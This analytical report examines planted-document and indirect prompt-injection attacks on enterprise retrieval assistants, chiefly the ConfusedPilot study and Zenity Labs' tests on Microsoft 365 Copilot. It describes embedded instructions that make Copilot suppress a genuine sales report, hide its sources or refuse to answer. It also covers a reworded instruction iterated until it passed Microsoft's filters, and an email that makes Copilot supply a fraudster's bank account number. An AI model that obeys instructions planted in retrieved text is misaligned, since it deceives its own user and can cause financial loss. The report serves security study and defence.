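# Planted documents in enterprise AI assistants: what the published attacks show, and how far they carry over to security triage

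## How an enterprise assistant turns stored files into an answer

Microsoft 365 Copilot and Slack AI are workplace assistants that answer employees' questions from their company's files, mail and messages. Both combine a search engine with a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. This combination is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and a product that uses it is a retrieval assistant. It can answer questions about things no public model could have learned, such as last quarter's sales or the company's rules on parental leave, and it can use an updated rule without anyone retraining the model.

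The answers are therefore only as reliable as the stored files. Since 2024, several groups of security researchers have shown that an employee with ordinary access rights, and in some cases an outsider, can change the answer someone else gets by putting text where that person's assistant will search. The attacker doesn't have to alter the model or get into that person's account. A file, page, message or email that an attacker places for this purpose is a planted document.

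Security teams also use retrieval assistants, and are considering them for jobs such as triage, the first decision on whether to dismiss, investigate or escalate a security alert. An analyst makes that decision partly by looking up what the company already knows about the machine, the account or the type of alert, and a retrieval assistant can do this lookup instead.

### One question, step by step

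Suppose Dana asks her AI assistant how long her company keeps recordings of customer calls. The answer, 90 days, is in the company's records policy.

Before a user asks a question, the system has already split the company's documents into passages, often a paragraph or so long, and turned each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors, so a search can find a passage that shares no words with the question. Microsoft's guide to semantic indexing for Copilot gives the example of "dog", "cat" and "pet", whose vectors are close together. The searchable store of passages and vectors is called the index.

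When Dana's question arrives, the system turns it into a vector as well and measures how close it lies to each passage. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For a question vector $q$ and a passage vector $p$ it is

$$\frac{q\cdot p}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. Dividing by the vectors' lengths means that only their directions affect the result. With two-number vectors, $q=(3,4)$ and $p=(4,3)$ give 24/25, or 0.96, while $q=(3,4)$ and $p=(4,-3)$ give 0. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers. Developers can query the index behind Copilot through the Retrieval API, and Microsoft defines the relevance score there as this quantity, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In the sample response in Microsoft's *Retrieve grounding data*, a question about setting up the company's private network returns four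 passages from two files, with scores from 0.67 to 0.84.

Dana's question might produce these scores, which are made up:

| Passage | What it covers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Records policy, section 4 | Staff delete call recordings after 90 days | 0.86 |
| Call-centre handbook | How to warn callers about recording | 0.71 |
| Minutes of a storage meeting | The cost of keeping audio files | 0.64 |
| Guide to video meetings | How to record a meeting | 0.58 |
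| Canteen menu | Lunch | 0.07 |

The system keeps only the best few. That handful is the retrieved set, and its size is k. With k = 3, Dana's retrieved set consists of the policy, the handbook and the minutes. Commercial products differ a good deal here. Copilot Studio, a tool with which companies build their own assistants, uses only the top three results when it searches SharePoint, the file-sharing system in Microsoft 365, according to Microsoft's troubleshooting notes. The Retrieval API returns up to 25 results, and Microsoft advises developers to pass all of them to the model. (That ceiling is for developers' applications; Copilot's own answers may draw on some other number.)

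The assistant now pastes the three passages into a prompt with Dana's question and the developer's standing instructions, and sends it to the model. Microsoft calls this grounding. The model writes that the company keeps recordings for 90 days, and the assistant adds a link to the records policy as a citation.

Real systems are more complicated than this. The index behind Copilot also matches keywords, and Microsoft's ranking takes account of whom a user works with, so a file from a close colleague may well rank above an equally similar one from a stranger. After the model replies, Copilot consults the index again before showing the answer. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024), a study of attacks on Copilot, also places a compliance check at this point. But none of these steps tests whether a passage is true. Cosine similarity measures closeness of subject, and a false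 passage about call recordings can be as close to Dana's question as the policy is.

Citations are the user's main protection. Microsoft tells Copilot users to review the sources and confirm critical details before they act on an answer. It also warns that an earlier version of a file can lead to an outdated answer, and suggests naming the exact file when several are similar. Stored documents therefore contradict each other even without an attacker, and a retrieval assistant has to handle that.

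### Who can put text in front of whom

An enterprise assistant searches with the permissions of the person asking. According to Microsoft's description of Copilot's architecture, when Dana asks a question, the assistant can draw only on her mail, her chats and documents she is allowed to open. This rule protects secrets but does little against planted documents, because an attacker only needs permission to write something that Dana can read. He doesn't need access to the records policy, a point RoyChowdhury and colleagues make about their own attacks on Copilot.

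How hard it is to get a file into someone else's search depends on the kind of sharing. Zenity Labs' *RAG Poisoning*, a demonstration by the research arm of a security company, covers one employee sharing a file directly with another. The file entered the second employee's Copilot searches even though he hadn't accepted it and didn't know about it. Both employees had accounts in the same company directory, and the post also warns about handing out guest accounts.

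According to Microsoft's account of the index, a link that works for everyone in the company adds the file only to the searches of people who have clicked on it. A Microsoft employee gave the same account on the company's community forum (Microsoft, 2025), adding that if a file is shared with the built-in group of everyone except external users, Copilot can return it to anybody in the organisation straight away. An attacker who can grant access to named colleagues, or to that group, is therefore much better placed than one who can only circulate a link and rely on people clicking it.

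Copilot's index covers the user's mailbox as well as files, so anyone who can send Dana an email can in principle add text to what her assistant searches. Companies can also attach outside systems through what Microsoft calls connectors, and anyone who can write in those systems can add text for the assistant too. Microsoft's sample responses include passages from a ServiceNow knowledge base, where companies often keep help-desk articles.

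The index lags behind the files. Microsoft says that it indexes new documents on shared SharePoint sites daily, and edits to already indexed documents immediately. If so, an attacker who can edit an existing file would wait less than one who uploads a new file. RoyChowdhury and colleagues timed Copilot and found that it took seconds to minutes to reflect both added and deleted files. A researcher who asks the target question too soon after uploading a file may therefore mistake a delay for a failed attack.

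### False content and embedded instructions

A planted document can influence the model in two ways. It may contain false content, which is an untrue claim without any instruction, such as a statement that the company keeps call recordings for a year. Or it may contain an embedded instruction, which is text that directs the model to do something, such as disregard other sources or leave out the citation. Many attacks use both.

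Security specialists call embedded instructions indirect prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says it occurs when an attacker with no direct access to an AI system writes something that the system treats as an instruction. In his example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV for the recruiter's screening software to follow.

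Such a line can work because the model receives the developer's instructions, Dana's question and the three passages as one continuous text. In older software, a program that queries a database can send the command and the user's input separately, so the database engine never runs the input as a command, whatever it contains. Language models have no equivalent. As David C explains, a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks some of the text as orders and the rest as material to work on. Developers can label the retrieved passages and train models to give priority to the developer's instructions. David C thinks these measures are worth having because they make attacks harder, but he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate the weakness completely.

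RoyChowdhury and colleagues note that honest documents also contain many instructions. If an employee asks for a summary of the season's sales that follows the company's guide to writing summaries, the assistant has to follow the instructions in that guide. Ignoring every instruction in retrieved passages would make the assistant safer but less useful.

False content can work even when the assistant never mistakes data for orders. An assistant that reports a one-year retention period because a retrieved file gives that figure is working as designed, and a perfect barrier between orders and data would leave the answer just as wrong. False content and planted orders can overlap, however. A planted sentence claiming that an older policy has lapsed is a statement, so it counts as false content, but it may lead the assistant to disregard the genuine policy much as an order to ignore it would.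 When experiments report only "poisoned documents", readers may be unable to tell which kind was tested, and therefore which defences have any chance of helping.

Security engineers called the underlying weakness the "confused deputy" problem long before language models existed. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells the lightly altered story of a compiler, a program that translates code, on a commercial time-sharing computer. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics, and it also wrote debugging output to any file the user named. When one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, the compiler wrote its output there and destroyed the billing records. Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from both its owner and its user, but no way to specify which one it was using. A retrieval assistant is in a similar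 position when it searches with Dana's permissions and then follows an instruction that somebody else wrote. Engineers could redesign Hardy's system, but David C thinks they can only limit the damage with a language model, which he calls an "inherently confusable deputy". The comparison is looser for an assistant that only answers questions, because the attacker mainly exploits the user's trust in it.

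### What happened to the correct document

For a planted document to work, the search has to retrieve it, and the model then has to give the answer the attacker wants. Zenity Labs describes the task in roughly this way, and PoisonedRAG formalizes the same two requirements. Neither requirement involves the competing document, which is the genuine document that answers the same question. Reports of successful attacks often leave it out too, although any of three quite different things may have happened to it.

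There may have been no competing document. If Dana's company never wrote down a retention period, the assistant finds only the planted file and repeats its figure of one year. A careful new employee with a search box might do the same. The assistant would also find only the planted file if the real policy were in a folder Dana cannot open, or had not been indexed yet.

The planted text may instead have pushed the competing document out of the retrieved set, which is called displacement. Suppose the attacker plants three passages that score 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88. The records policy, at 0.86, drops from first place to fourth, and with k = 3 the model never receives it. If the genuine passage would otherwise rank in place r, the attacker needs k − r + 1 passages that score above it. In Dana's case that is three, and it would be 25 if k were 25. If the policy had originally ranked third, with k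 = 3, one passage would be enough. The passages need not come from separate files, because the system splits a long document into many passages.

The remaining possibility is an override, in which the model receives the competing document but still gives the planted answer. One planted passage at 0.90 leaves room for the policy in the prompt, which then contains both "90 days" and "one year". If the model reports the conflict or gives the policy's answer, the attack has failed or at least been exposed. But the model may have little basis for choosing between them, because Microsoft's Retrieval API returns passages in no particular order and supplies the title and author only if the developer asks for them.

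An override is the most troubling of the three for a company that keeps good records, because having the right document on file did not prevent the wrong answer. Attack success rate, the figure usually reported, is the share of target questions that receive the attacker's chosen answer. It does not separate overrides from the other two. A rate of 90 per cent is a much stronger result when correct text appeared alongside the planted text than when nothing contradicted it.

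If a tester asks the question before planting anything, a correct answer proves that a competing document existed and that the search could find it. Displacement and override are harder to tell apart from the outside, because both can produce a wrong answer that cites only the planted file. Researchers who build their own retrieval assistant can log the retrieved set, but with a commercial product they generally have to infer it. RoyChowdhury and colleagues hold that Copilot's model had the genuine document in its prompt and left it out of the answer. Their evidence is fairly good, since Copilot presented the genuine document and the false one side by side when they planted false content alone.

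## ConfusedPilot: a false sales report in SharePoint

RoyChowdhury and colleagues studied how a dishonest employee could affect the answers Microsoft 365 Copilot gives a colleague. All five researchers were at the University of Texas at Austin, and one of them, Mohit Tiwari, is also chief executive of Symmetry Systems, a data-security company. They published the study in August 2024 and last revised it on 23 October. The main timings are the same in that version as in version 3. They also left some odd details in the sample answers uncorrected, and these affect how much the study proves.

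The attacker in the study is an employee who can save a file on the company's shared drive and let colleagues open it. She can't type into anyone else's chat with Copilot, retrain the model, raise her own permissions or break into the software. She may want Copilot to give a colleague information that is false, true but one-sided, or confidential.

The researchers illustrate this with a made-up company that sells fleece jackets in a region called Whoville. Alice manages the region's sales and writes a report each season. Bob, the executive sales director, uses it to decide whether to expand. Eve, a saleswoman in Alice's division, has no part in Bob's decision but wants to damage the company's business in Whoville, so she writes a rival report.

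| | Alice's report | Eve's report |
|---|---|---|
| North Whoville | $11.1m, up 65% | $1.1m, down 65% |
| West Whoville | $14.1m, up 25% | $4.1m, down 25% |
| South Whoville | $25.3m, up 35% | $5.3m, down 35% |
| Conclusion | Expand into East Whoville | Shut down sales in Whoville |

The attack does not require access to the victim's other files, but in this example Eve can open Alice's report, and her forgery follows its layout line by line. An attacker who had never seen the genuine report would have to guess its layout.

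### The attack that failed

At first Eve simply shared her report. When Bob asked about fleece jacket sales in Whoville, Copilot first gave Eve's version, in which sales were falling and the company planned to pull out. It then gave Alice's, in which sales were rising and the company planned to expand, and linked to both files. The researchers count this attack as a failure, because Bob would presumably suspect that one report was false, and Eve's would come under question. They conclude that false content alone isn't enough to compromise Copilot's answer.

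That is a little too general, because Alice had already answered the question in a file that Bob could open. If she hadn't written her report yet, Eve's would have been the only one to find. Bob also had to read to the end to see Alice's version, since Eve's came first, and the printed answer didn't show that Alice runs the region and Eve works under her. Still, it is a clear example of false content failing to suppress a competing document.

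### One added instruction

Eve then added an instruction to the false report, telling the assistant to give her file precedence over all others and leave the others out. When Bob asked the same question again, Copilot described and linked to only the false report, and concluded that the company planned to shut down its Whoville operations. Alice's file was still on the drive, but the answer didn't mention it.

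According to the researchers, the instruction had the same effect at the beginning, middle or end of the file. They list three wordings, one of which combines an order with a false claim that the planted file is newer than everything else on the subject. They don't break down the results by wording.

The comparison with the failed attack is the most valuable part of the study because it suggests that Eve's second report overrode Alice's rather than displacing it from the retrieved set. Eve planted one short report both times, and the first left room for Alice's. The researchers also interpret the result as an override, but they couldn't look inside Copilot to confirm it.

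The sample answers might offer further evidence. The answer that cites only Eve's report gives sales of $11.1m, $14.1m and $25.3m for the three regions. It combines Alice's amounts with Eve's downward percentages. Eve's file doesn't contain those amounts, so if Copilot produced this answer, the model must have had Alice's report in its context. Bob would also find this answer harder to recognize as false than a copy of Eve's report, because he could check the amounts against the company's accounts and find them correct.

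But it seems likelier that the researchers made a mistake when they wrote up the examples, because several other details don't fit either. In the failed attack, the claims from Eve's report link to Alice's file and vice versa. In the successful one, Copilot reports a plan to shut down operations, but the planted report as printed no longer contains that sentence. One of the later answers has a description of a dead link in place of the link, so at least some of the text isn't a literal transcript.

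RoyChowdhury and colleagues, however, claim on their project page that Copilot can attribute the false information to someone other than the attacker, so they evidently regard some of the mixing as real behaviour. Screenshots of the original answers would settle this, but the paper contains only retyped text.

### No source, or no answer

In a further test, Eve hid her role by adding an instruction to her report to keep its source out of the reply. Copilot gave the false account without any link, so Bob could no longer follow Microsoft's advice to open the source and check. RoyChowdhury and colleagues point out that he might assume an unsourced answer comes from the model's training and trust it more than he should. If he instead rejects every answer without a link, they consider Copilot useless to him.

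Rejecting answers that lack a source link seems a better habit than ConfusedPilot acknowledges. Copilot normally links to the files it uses, so an answer about the company's own sales without a link is suspicious in itself. But employees would have to notice that the link is missing, even on a busy day.

Eve can also stop Copilot from answering. If she labels her report as confidential and not to be shared, Copilot tells Bob that the security policy doesn't allow it to respond. Eve can't spread her own figures this way, but Bob can no longer get Alice's report through Copilot and would have to find it by hand, even though it is an ordinary file that he is entitled to read.

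The researchers give two inconsistent explanations for why this works. In their summary of the attacks, a content filter blocks the document that carries the label. But if the filter had blocked only Eve's file, Bob would still have received a correct answer from Alice's. Elsewhere they suggest that the model applies the label to everything in the prompt, which fits the refusal better. An outsider can't easily tell whether a filter or the model produced the reply. The difference would matter to Microsoft, because adjusting a filter is much easier than changing how a model handles the text it receives.

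### Files that are no longer there

The remaining two attacks exploit the delay before Copilot's index reflects a change to a file. Eve shares her false report, waits, and deletes it. If Bob asks his question soon afterwards, Copilot still answers from the indexed copy, and the link in the answer leads to an error page. RoyChowdhury and colleagues argue that Bob then cannot find out who was behind the report. Their sample answer weakens this argument because the dead link still has Eve's name on it, although the sentence above it names Alice as the author.

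The deleted report in the printed example contains no embedded instruction, yet Copilot gives only the false version. In the failed attack, a very similar report, also without an instruction, led Copilot to give both versions. The researchers don't explain the difference. They may have left the instruction out of the printed text, since they mention elsewhere that they also tried deleting a report after the instruction had taken effect.

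The same delay can expose secrets. Suppose a manager shares a confidential file with the wrong colleague and withdraws access before the colleague opens it. That wouldn't normally be considered a leak, but if Copilot indexed the file in the meantime, its answers to the colleague might include the file's contents.

The researchers timed how long removed material stayed available, testing both whole files and passages cut from files that were otherwise left in place. They asked Copilot to produce both text answers and new documents from the removed material.

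| What someone removed | Still in text answers for | Still usable in new documents for |
|---|---|---|
| False passage from a planted file | 74 seconds | 39 seconds |
| Whole planted file | 42 seconds | not at all |
| Passage from a genuine file | 183 seconds | 143 seconds |
| Whole genuine file | 164 seconds | not at all |

These windows are short. To profit from a deleted report, Eve would have to delete it no more than about a minute before Bob asked, and she can't control when he asks. A leak is easier to exploit because the attacker asks the question herself and has nearly three minutes to do it. But RoyChowdhury and colleagues timed only deletions, not the accident they describe, in which a file's owner has withdrawn access. They also don't explain why genuine text lingered two to four times as long as planted text.

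### When an answer becomes a document

False information could last much longer if somebody saved Copilot's answer. Bob might paste it into a planning memo and share the memo with his staff. Copilot would then index the memo, and other employees might receive Eve's claims from a file that Bob wrote in good faith. If Eve deleted her original report, an auditor would trace the error to Bob.

RoyChowdhury and colleagues call this a cascading attack. They report combining two of their attacks and mention deleting the planted report after it changed Copilot's answers. They don't give timings or a sample answer drawn from a saved memo, so the later steps are a scenario.

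The scenario also has a gap, because Copilot's answer repeats Eve's claims but, in the printed samples, not the instruction that suppressed Alice's report. Bob's memo would therefore contain false content without the instruction, and false content alone failed at the start. After Eve had deleted her report, a colleague who asked about fleece jackets should get both the memo and Alice's figures. The memo would still do more damage than Eve's file did, because the contradiction would now be between a regional manager and her superior, and a reader might well side with Bob.

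### How long the attacks took

For the timing tests, the researchers filled SharePoint with files made from HotpotQA, a public collection of texts for testing question-answering systems. They then added between 100 and 500 genuine files on the target topic, plus planted files amounting to 1 or 10 per cent of that number. They put the same question to Copilot over and over and recorded when the answer changed. These are the delays in seconds at the two ends of the range:

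| Effect | 100 genuine, 1 planted | 100 genuine, 10 planted | 500 genuine, 5 planted | 500 genuine, 50 planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the false report appears | 74 | 84 | 336 | 406 |
| The link disappears | 213 | 262 | 623 | 687 |
| Copilot refuses to answer | 284 | 374 | 672 | 712 |

The quickest attack took a little over a minute and the slowest about twelve. Attacks took longer when there were more genuine files or more planted ones. RoyChowdhury and colleagues attribute this to the extra files Copilot had to index and retrieve. If that's right, part of the delay came from the experimental setup, because the genuine files were new to the index too. In a real company, most of them would have been in the index for months.

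The other two attacks took far less time once the instruction to use only the false report had taken effect. With 100 genuine files and one planted file, the link disappeared after 38 seconds and the refusal came after 57 seconds.

In the tests with 500 genuine files and 5 planted ones, the first attack took 336 seconds when the attacker, Eve, had access to all the genuine files, and 587 seconds when she had access to half of them. But Copilot searches with the permissions of the person who asks, so Eve's access to other people's files shouldn't affect Bob's answer. ConfusedPilot doesn't explain the difference or say how many times the researchers repeated each test. The difference may only reflect how busy Copilot's index was at the time.

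These numbers are times, not success rates, and neither version 3 nor the final version gives a success rate. The procedure couldn't have produced one, because the researchers kept asking until the answer changed. An attack that worked on one attempt in ten would still get a time in the table, only a longer one. The researchers also don't report whether the answer stayed changed, and language models often give different answers to the same question. The timings do show modest repeatability, since the answer changed in all 50 combinations of attack and file numbers in the full table.

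The timing tests are also weaker evidence of an override than the sales example. The researchers describe the genuine files as related to the topic, but they don't say that any of them answered the question. In the tests with 50 planted files, those files could also have displaced the genuine ones, since that many passages could fill the retrieved set of any product whose limits the previous section gave. The tests with a single planted file among 100 genuine ones largely avoid this problem, but it's still unclear what the genuine files contained.

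It is also unclear how many different questions the attack works on. RoyChowdhury and colleagues claim that their fixed instruction affects any question on the topic, unlike PoisonedRAG, a laboratory attack that tailors its planted text to particular questions. Their printed examples contain only two questions, both about fleece jackets in Whoville.

### Why the researchers think the attacks work

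RoyChowdhury and colleagues attribute the three attacks that rely on embedded instructions to the model receiving instructions and retrieved data in a single stream of text. They consider giving the model a separate input for each and having it follow only what arrives through the instruction input. But they note that this would also block legitimate instructions in retrieved documents, such as those in the company's guide to writing summaries.

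A system might follow instructions only in files that the user has named for that purpose. This rule would allow the guide in that example, which the user pointed to, and exclude Eve's report, which Bob never asked Copilot to follow. It would help, but many legitimate notices in company documents apply without anyone invoking them. Examples include a notice that a new expenses policy replaces the old one, a ban on sharing a personnel file, and a request to keep the author of an internal complaint anonymous.

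Eve's instructions imitate these notices, but an assistant that ignored all such notices would quote expired policies and reveal information it should withhold. The hard part is deciding whether a notice's author has the authority to issue it, which can't be determined from the text alone. For example, Alice can withdraw her own report, but Eve can't. The assistant would need to know who wrote each file and what that person is allowed to decide, and someone at the company would have to keep that information up to date.

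The researchers also see a deeper problem inside the model. Operating systems can track where data came from and restrict where it may go, which is called information flow control. Companies can apply it to what enters and leaves a language model, but they don't track data inside the model. Once Eve's and Alice's figures are in the same prompt, nothing tracks which parts of the answer came from which report. RoyChowdhury and colleagues know of no existing system that does this tracking inside a language model as it runs.

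The two attacks with deleted files work because Copilot updates its index only at intervals. Checking every file for changes each time someone asks a question would be slow and expensive. The researchers think a company can live with the delay if the material is public or barely confidential, or if people treat Copilot's answers as non-binding advice. Updating the index more often would reduce the problem without changing the model.

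On their project page, the researchers instead call the misuse of such systems, through badly configured access controls and data security, the main culprit. Their own example doesn't fit that explanation well, because Eve works in the sales division and shares a sales report with the sales director, which no sensible access rule would forbid. Tighter permissions would reduce the number of people who could do what she did, which is useful in a large company, but they wouldn't have stopped her. The researchers also warn on the same page that a perfect hierarchy of access is very hard to build.

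It is also unclear which protections the attacks got past. The paper describes Copilot as a production system with all its security mechanisms in place, but it also recommends adding Prompt Shields, Microsoft's detector for embedded instructions, and doesn't say whether the detector was running during the tests.

### Wider claims about the attack

The project page, which advertises a talk at the DEF CON hacker conference, contains two claims that sound stronger than the results. One is that the attack persists after the attacker deletes the planted file. The attack lasts 42 seconds on average after she deletes the file, or 74 seconds if she deletes only the false passage. It lasts longer only if somebody saves the answer.

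The researchers also say they have seen the problem in other retrieval assistants, built on Llama, Vicuna and OpenAI models. This may well be true, because the mixing of instructions and data they describe isn't unique to Copilot. But they publish no tests of those systems, and all their measurements come from one product.

Some press coverage went further. Infosecurity Magazine's *New ConfusedPilot Attack Targets AI Systems with Data Poisoning* reported that the attack needs only basic access, which fairly describes Eve's position. It also reported a significant potential for widespread disruption, because 65 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use retrieval assistants or plan to. That figure doesn't show how many of those companies' assistants would follow Eve's instruction.

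Sivesind (2024), writing for SecureWorld, described a strategy that manipulates authentication and access control systems. The researchers did not test this. In their attack, Eve keeps her original permissions, and they expressly exclude attacks that raise her permissions.

ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot could have serious vulnerabilities after researchers reveal data leak issues* presented the study mainly as a leak of company data, and The Stack, more cautiously, also mentioned corporate secrets. The leak is the least developed part of the study. Copilot could still repeat deleted text for about three minutes, but the researchers print no sample answer showing this. The false sales report is much better documented.

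Neither the paper nor the project page mentions a reply from Microsoft or a fix to Copilot. The researchers also don't name the language model Copilot was using in 2024. So if someone repeats the test today and gets both reports back, they can't tell whether Microsoft fixed the weakness or switched to a model that happens to respond differently to Eve's instruction.

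## Zenity's tests: a false chief executive and false bank details in Copilot

The attacker in ConfusedPilot worked for the company she deceived. In the same month, August 2024, the security company Zenity showed that an outsider could also change Copilot's answers by sending an email. Its research arm, Zenity Labs, published the tests in a series of posts between 3 and 14 August. Tamir Ishay Sharbat, who wrote most of the technical posts, first tested a question that no genuine document answered, and later one that a genuine spreadsheet answered. Between the two, he reported an attack that failed.

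### The next chief executive of Microsoft

Sharbat's first attacker is Jane Smith, an employee who has fallen out with her colleague Kris. She wants Kris's Copilot to tell him that Tamir Sharbat, the researcher, will be Microsoft's next chief executive. She has a language model write text intended to make another model give this answer, saves it in a Word file titled "Microsoft Update", and shares the file with Kris. When Kris asks Copilot who Microsoft's next chief executive will be, it names Sharbat.

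Zenity Labs mentions no genuine document with a different answer, and it's hard to think of one. Microsoft hadn't announced a successor to Satya Nadella, so no honest file could have named somebody else. Files that describe Nadella as chief executive may well have been available, but they don't contradict a claim about who comes after him. Only a document saying that Microsoft hadn't chosen anyone would do that. People seldom record that something hasn't happened, which makes questions about things that haven't happened easy targets. If an employee asks when the company is closing its Leeds office, and it has no such plans, the planted file may be the only one that mentions a closure.

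The file seems to have contained only false content. Sharbat doesn't mention any instructions to Copilot in it, and he introduces embedded instructions as a new subject in his next post. If so, the result fits well with ConfusedPilot's failed attack. False content didn't suppress a genuine report in that attack, but there was nothing to suppress in this test.

Copilot still did badly. According to Sharbat, it stated the claim outright, even though a colleague's Word file is weak evidence about who will run Microsoft. A careful assistant would have said that the claim came from Jane's file and that nothing else confirmed it. Copilot did display the file it had used, with Jane as the author, and Sharbat concedes that this might raise questions.

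The test used one question and no competing document, so it can't establish his claim that an attacker can do the same for any question and any answer. His next post contained a counterexample.

### Ten emojis and a spreadsheet

In the first part of Zenity Labs' *Indirect Prompt Injection*, published three days later, Sharbat turned to embedded instructions. He tried to make Copilot ignore the user's request and print emojis. This output is harmless, and it makes success easy to recognize, because Copilot wouldn't normally answer a question about a supplier with a row of emojis. He reports four tests, the last with a reworded instruction:

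| Request to Copilot | Genuine material on the subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize a particular file, which is the planted one | None needed | Ten emojis |
| What do you know about katanas? | None mentioned | Emojis |
| What are the bank details of Gamma Inc? | A spreadsheet containing them | The real bank details |
| A question with other files also available | Other files, contents not described | Emojis |

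Sharbat acknowledges that the first test was only a warm-up, because no victim would ask for a summary of a file he doesn't know exists. In the second test, Copilot found the planted file by searching for katanas.

The third test is the most informative. Sharbat prepared the planted file as before, but Copilot took the bank details from the real Excel file and gave them correctly. Sharbat eventually wanted to substitute a false account number, but at this stage the planted file still contained a request for emojis, so Copilot didn't yet have two account numbers to choose between.

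The obvious explanation is that Copilot had a good answer to this question, whereas the planted file about katanas had no competition. But the planted file may not have reached the model at all, for instance because the spreadsheet and other files about Gamma ranked above it. Sharbat doesn't report checking this. He assumed that the model had received the instruction but given it too little weight, so he tried to make the instruction take priority over everything else.

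Microsoft's protections blocked some of his reworded versions, so he kept changing the wording until one got through. He calls the final version robust and writes that it consistently produces emojis whatever the question, even with other files in the mix. He doesn't say how often he tried it or whether any of the other files answered the question. If they included Gamma's spreadsheet, the final version overrode the document that had made the earlier attempt fail, which is a much stronger result than overriding files that were merely on the same subject.

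Getting the model to give a false account number could be harder or easier than getting it to print emojis. It could be harder because the model has to answer the question but take the key fact from the wrong source, possibly with the right number a few lines away, whereas it can print emojis by ignoring the question. It could be easier because a sentence about a supplier's bank account looks normal in a company file, while a request for ten emojis looks out of place.

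In the second part of Zenity Labs' *Indirect Prompt Injection*, published on 8 August, Sharbat used planted instructions to make Copilot do other harmless things. When he asked about a company called Gamma LLC, Copilot talked about Satya Nadella instead. In another test, it carried out an unrelated assignment and took only the planted file into account. In a third, it searched the web for the NBA champions, but only after he had switched on web search, which was off by default. Sharbat mentions switching bank account numbers as a possible use of the method but doesn't demonstrate it in the post.

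### An email with the wrong account number

On the same day, Sharbat and Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder and chief technology officer, did present that use at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. In their scenario, an employee has to pay a supplier called TechCorp Solutions and asks Copilot for its bank details. An attacker has already sent the employee an email. According to the slides, Black Hat's *Living off Microsoft Copilot* (2024), the email contains bank details for TechCorp, with an account number the attacker chose, and an instruction to use only this source. Copilot gives the employee the attacker's number and links to a genuine file.

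The email therefore combines false content with an embedded instruction, as Eve's second report did in ConfusedPilot. The employee doesn't have to open the email for the attack to work. In a preview for TechTarget's *Zenity CTO on dangers of Microsoft Copilot prompt injections* (2024), Bargury put the text in the email's underlying code, so the message looked harmless to a human reader.

Jane needed an account in the same company directory as Kris, but this attacker needs only an email address. In Zenity Labs' *Copilot Vulnerable to RCE* (2024), Bargury writes that a Teams message or a calendar invitation would also do, and that Copilot reads Teams messages from outsiders even if the user hasn't accepted them. The slides add that Copilot doesn't distinguish these messages from internal ones. They illustrate this with a real Kris Smith and a fake one. (EchoLeak, a later attack on Copilot that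 also begins with an email, steals data instead of falsifying an answer.)

The attacker also has to guess roughly what the employee will ask. Bargury considers this very easy because Microsoft suggests ready-made prompts, such as one to summarize the user's email. That is a good argument for his other demonstrations, where such a request is enough, but it's less convincing for bank details. The attacker has to know which suppliers the company pays, and someone has to ask Copilot for the account number instead of looking it up in the accounts. When Sharbat first described the idea, he imagined a victim too lazy to open the Excel file.

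Fraudsters were sending companies false bank details long before Copilot existed. Typically, an email that seems to come from a supplier gives a new account number, and the fraud works only if the employee believes it. In Zenity's test, the employee never has to see the email, because an assistant he uses every day gives him the false number in reply to his own question. This removes some of the usual warning signs, such as an odd sender address or an urgent tone. A finance department would still catch the false number if it paid only to accounts on an approved list, or phoned the supplier before using a new one.

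MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, later added the demonstration to ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, as AML.CS0026, "Financial Transaction Hijacking with M365 Copilot as an Insider". The insider in the title is Copilot. A copy of the record in PromptRiskDB's *Citations* is dated 8 August 2024 and classifies the case as an exercise. Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS* describes the victim transferring funds to the attacker and suffering a loss, but this is part of the scenario, and nobody is known to have lost money.

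The ATLAS case doesn't independently confirm the result either. Zenity worked with MITRE on it, and the record cites Bargury's post on Twitter, Zenity's video and an article in The Register. In the article, Microsoft said that it was investigating the reports and continuously improving its systems, but neither confirmed nor disputed the attack.

### Whether Copilot had the real details

Several pieces of evidence suggest that TechCorp's real bank details were in a file that Copilot could find, and that Copilot had retrieved them. If they hadn't been in any such file, the demonstration would only have repeated the trick with the chief executive.

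Journalists who interviewed Bargury report that the attack replaced a correct account number. TechTarget writes that Copilot replaced one set of bank details with another. In *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers*, Schwartz (2024) describes an email that replaces a correct account number with the attacker's and leaves the reference information unchanged. Bargury told him that the answer was "still pointing to valid information that this victim actually created". In the list of demonstrations in Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* (2024), Bargury also writes that the attack keeps the original file references.

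Zenity Labs' *Phantom References in Microsoft Copilot*, by Sharbat and his colleague Gal Malka, was published three days after the talk and explains how Copilot produces these links. For each link, the model writes a number that refers to a position in the list of sources Copilot has gathered for the question. The program that displays the answer then turns the number into a link. Nothing in this process checks that the linked source supports the sentence next to it.

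Sharbat and Malka asked Copilot to attach links it would otherwise have left out, and it did. They could also place a genuine link beside text they chose. But they write that the trick works for files, emails and websites only if Copilot has included them in its context.

So if the false bank details came with a link to the victim's genuine file, Copilot must have retrieved that file. One slide also labels some of an answer's references as malicious emails and others as genuine search results. That slide seems to show a stage before the researchers controlled the links, since it notes that references let the user detect the attack. It is still direct evidence that planted and genuine material could reach Copilot together.

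An override is the most likely explanation, but this evidence doesn't quite prove it. Copilot retrieves passages, and the one from the genuine file might not have included the account number. That would be a little surprising, since the question was about bank details and Copilot had found the right ones without difficulty in the earlier test with Gamma Inc. The instruction to disregard other sources also suggests that Zenity expected competition from them. However, Zenity's written accounts of the demonstration include neither the retrieved passages nor Copilot's answer to the same question before the email arrived, either of which would have made the case much stronger. The researchers could probably have supplied the retrieved passages, because another slide contrasts the reference information sent to the user's screen with what the model receives.

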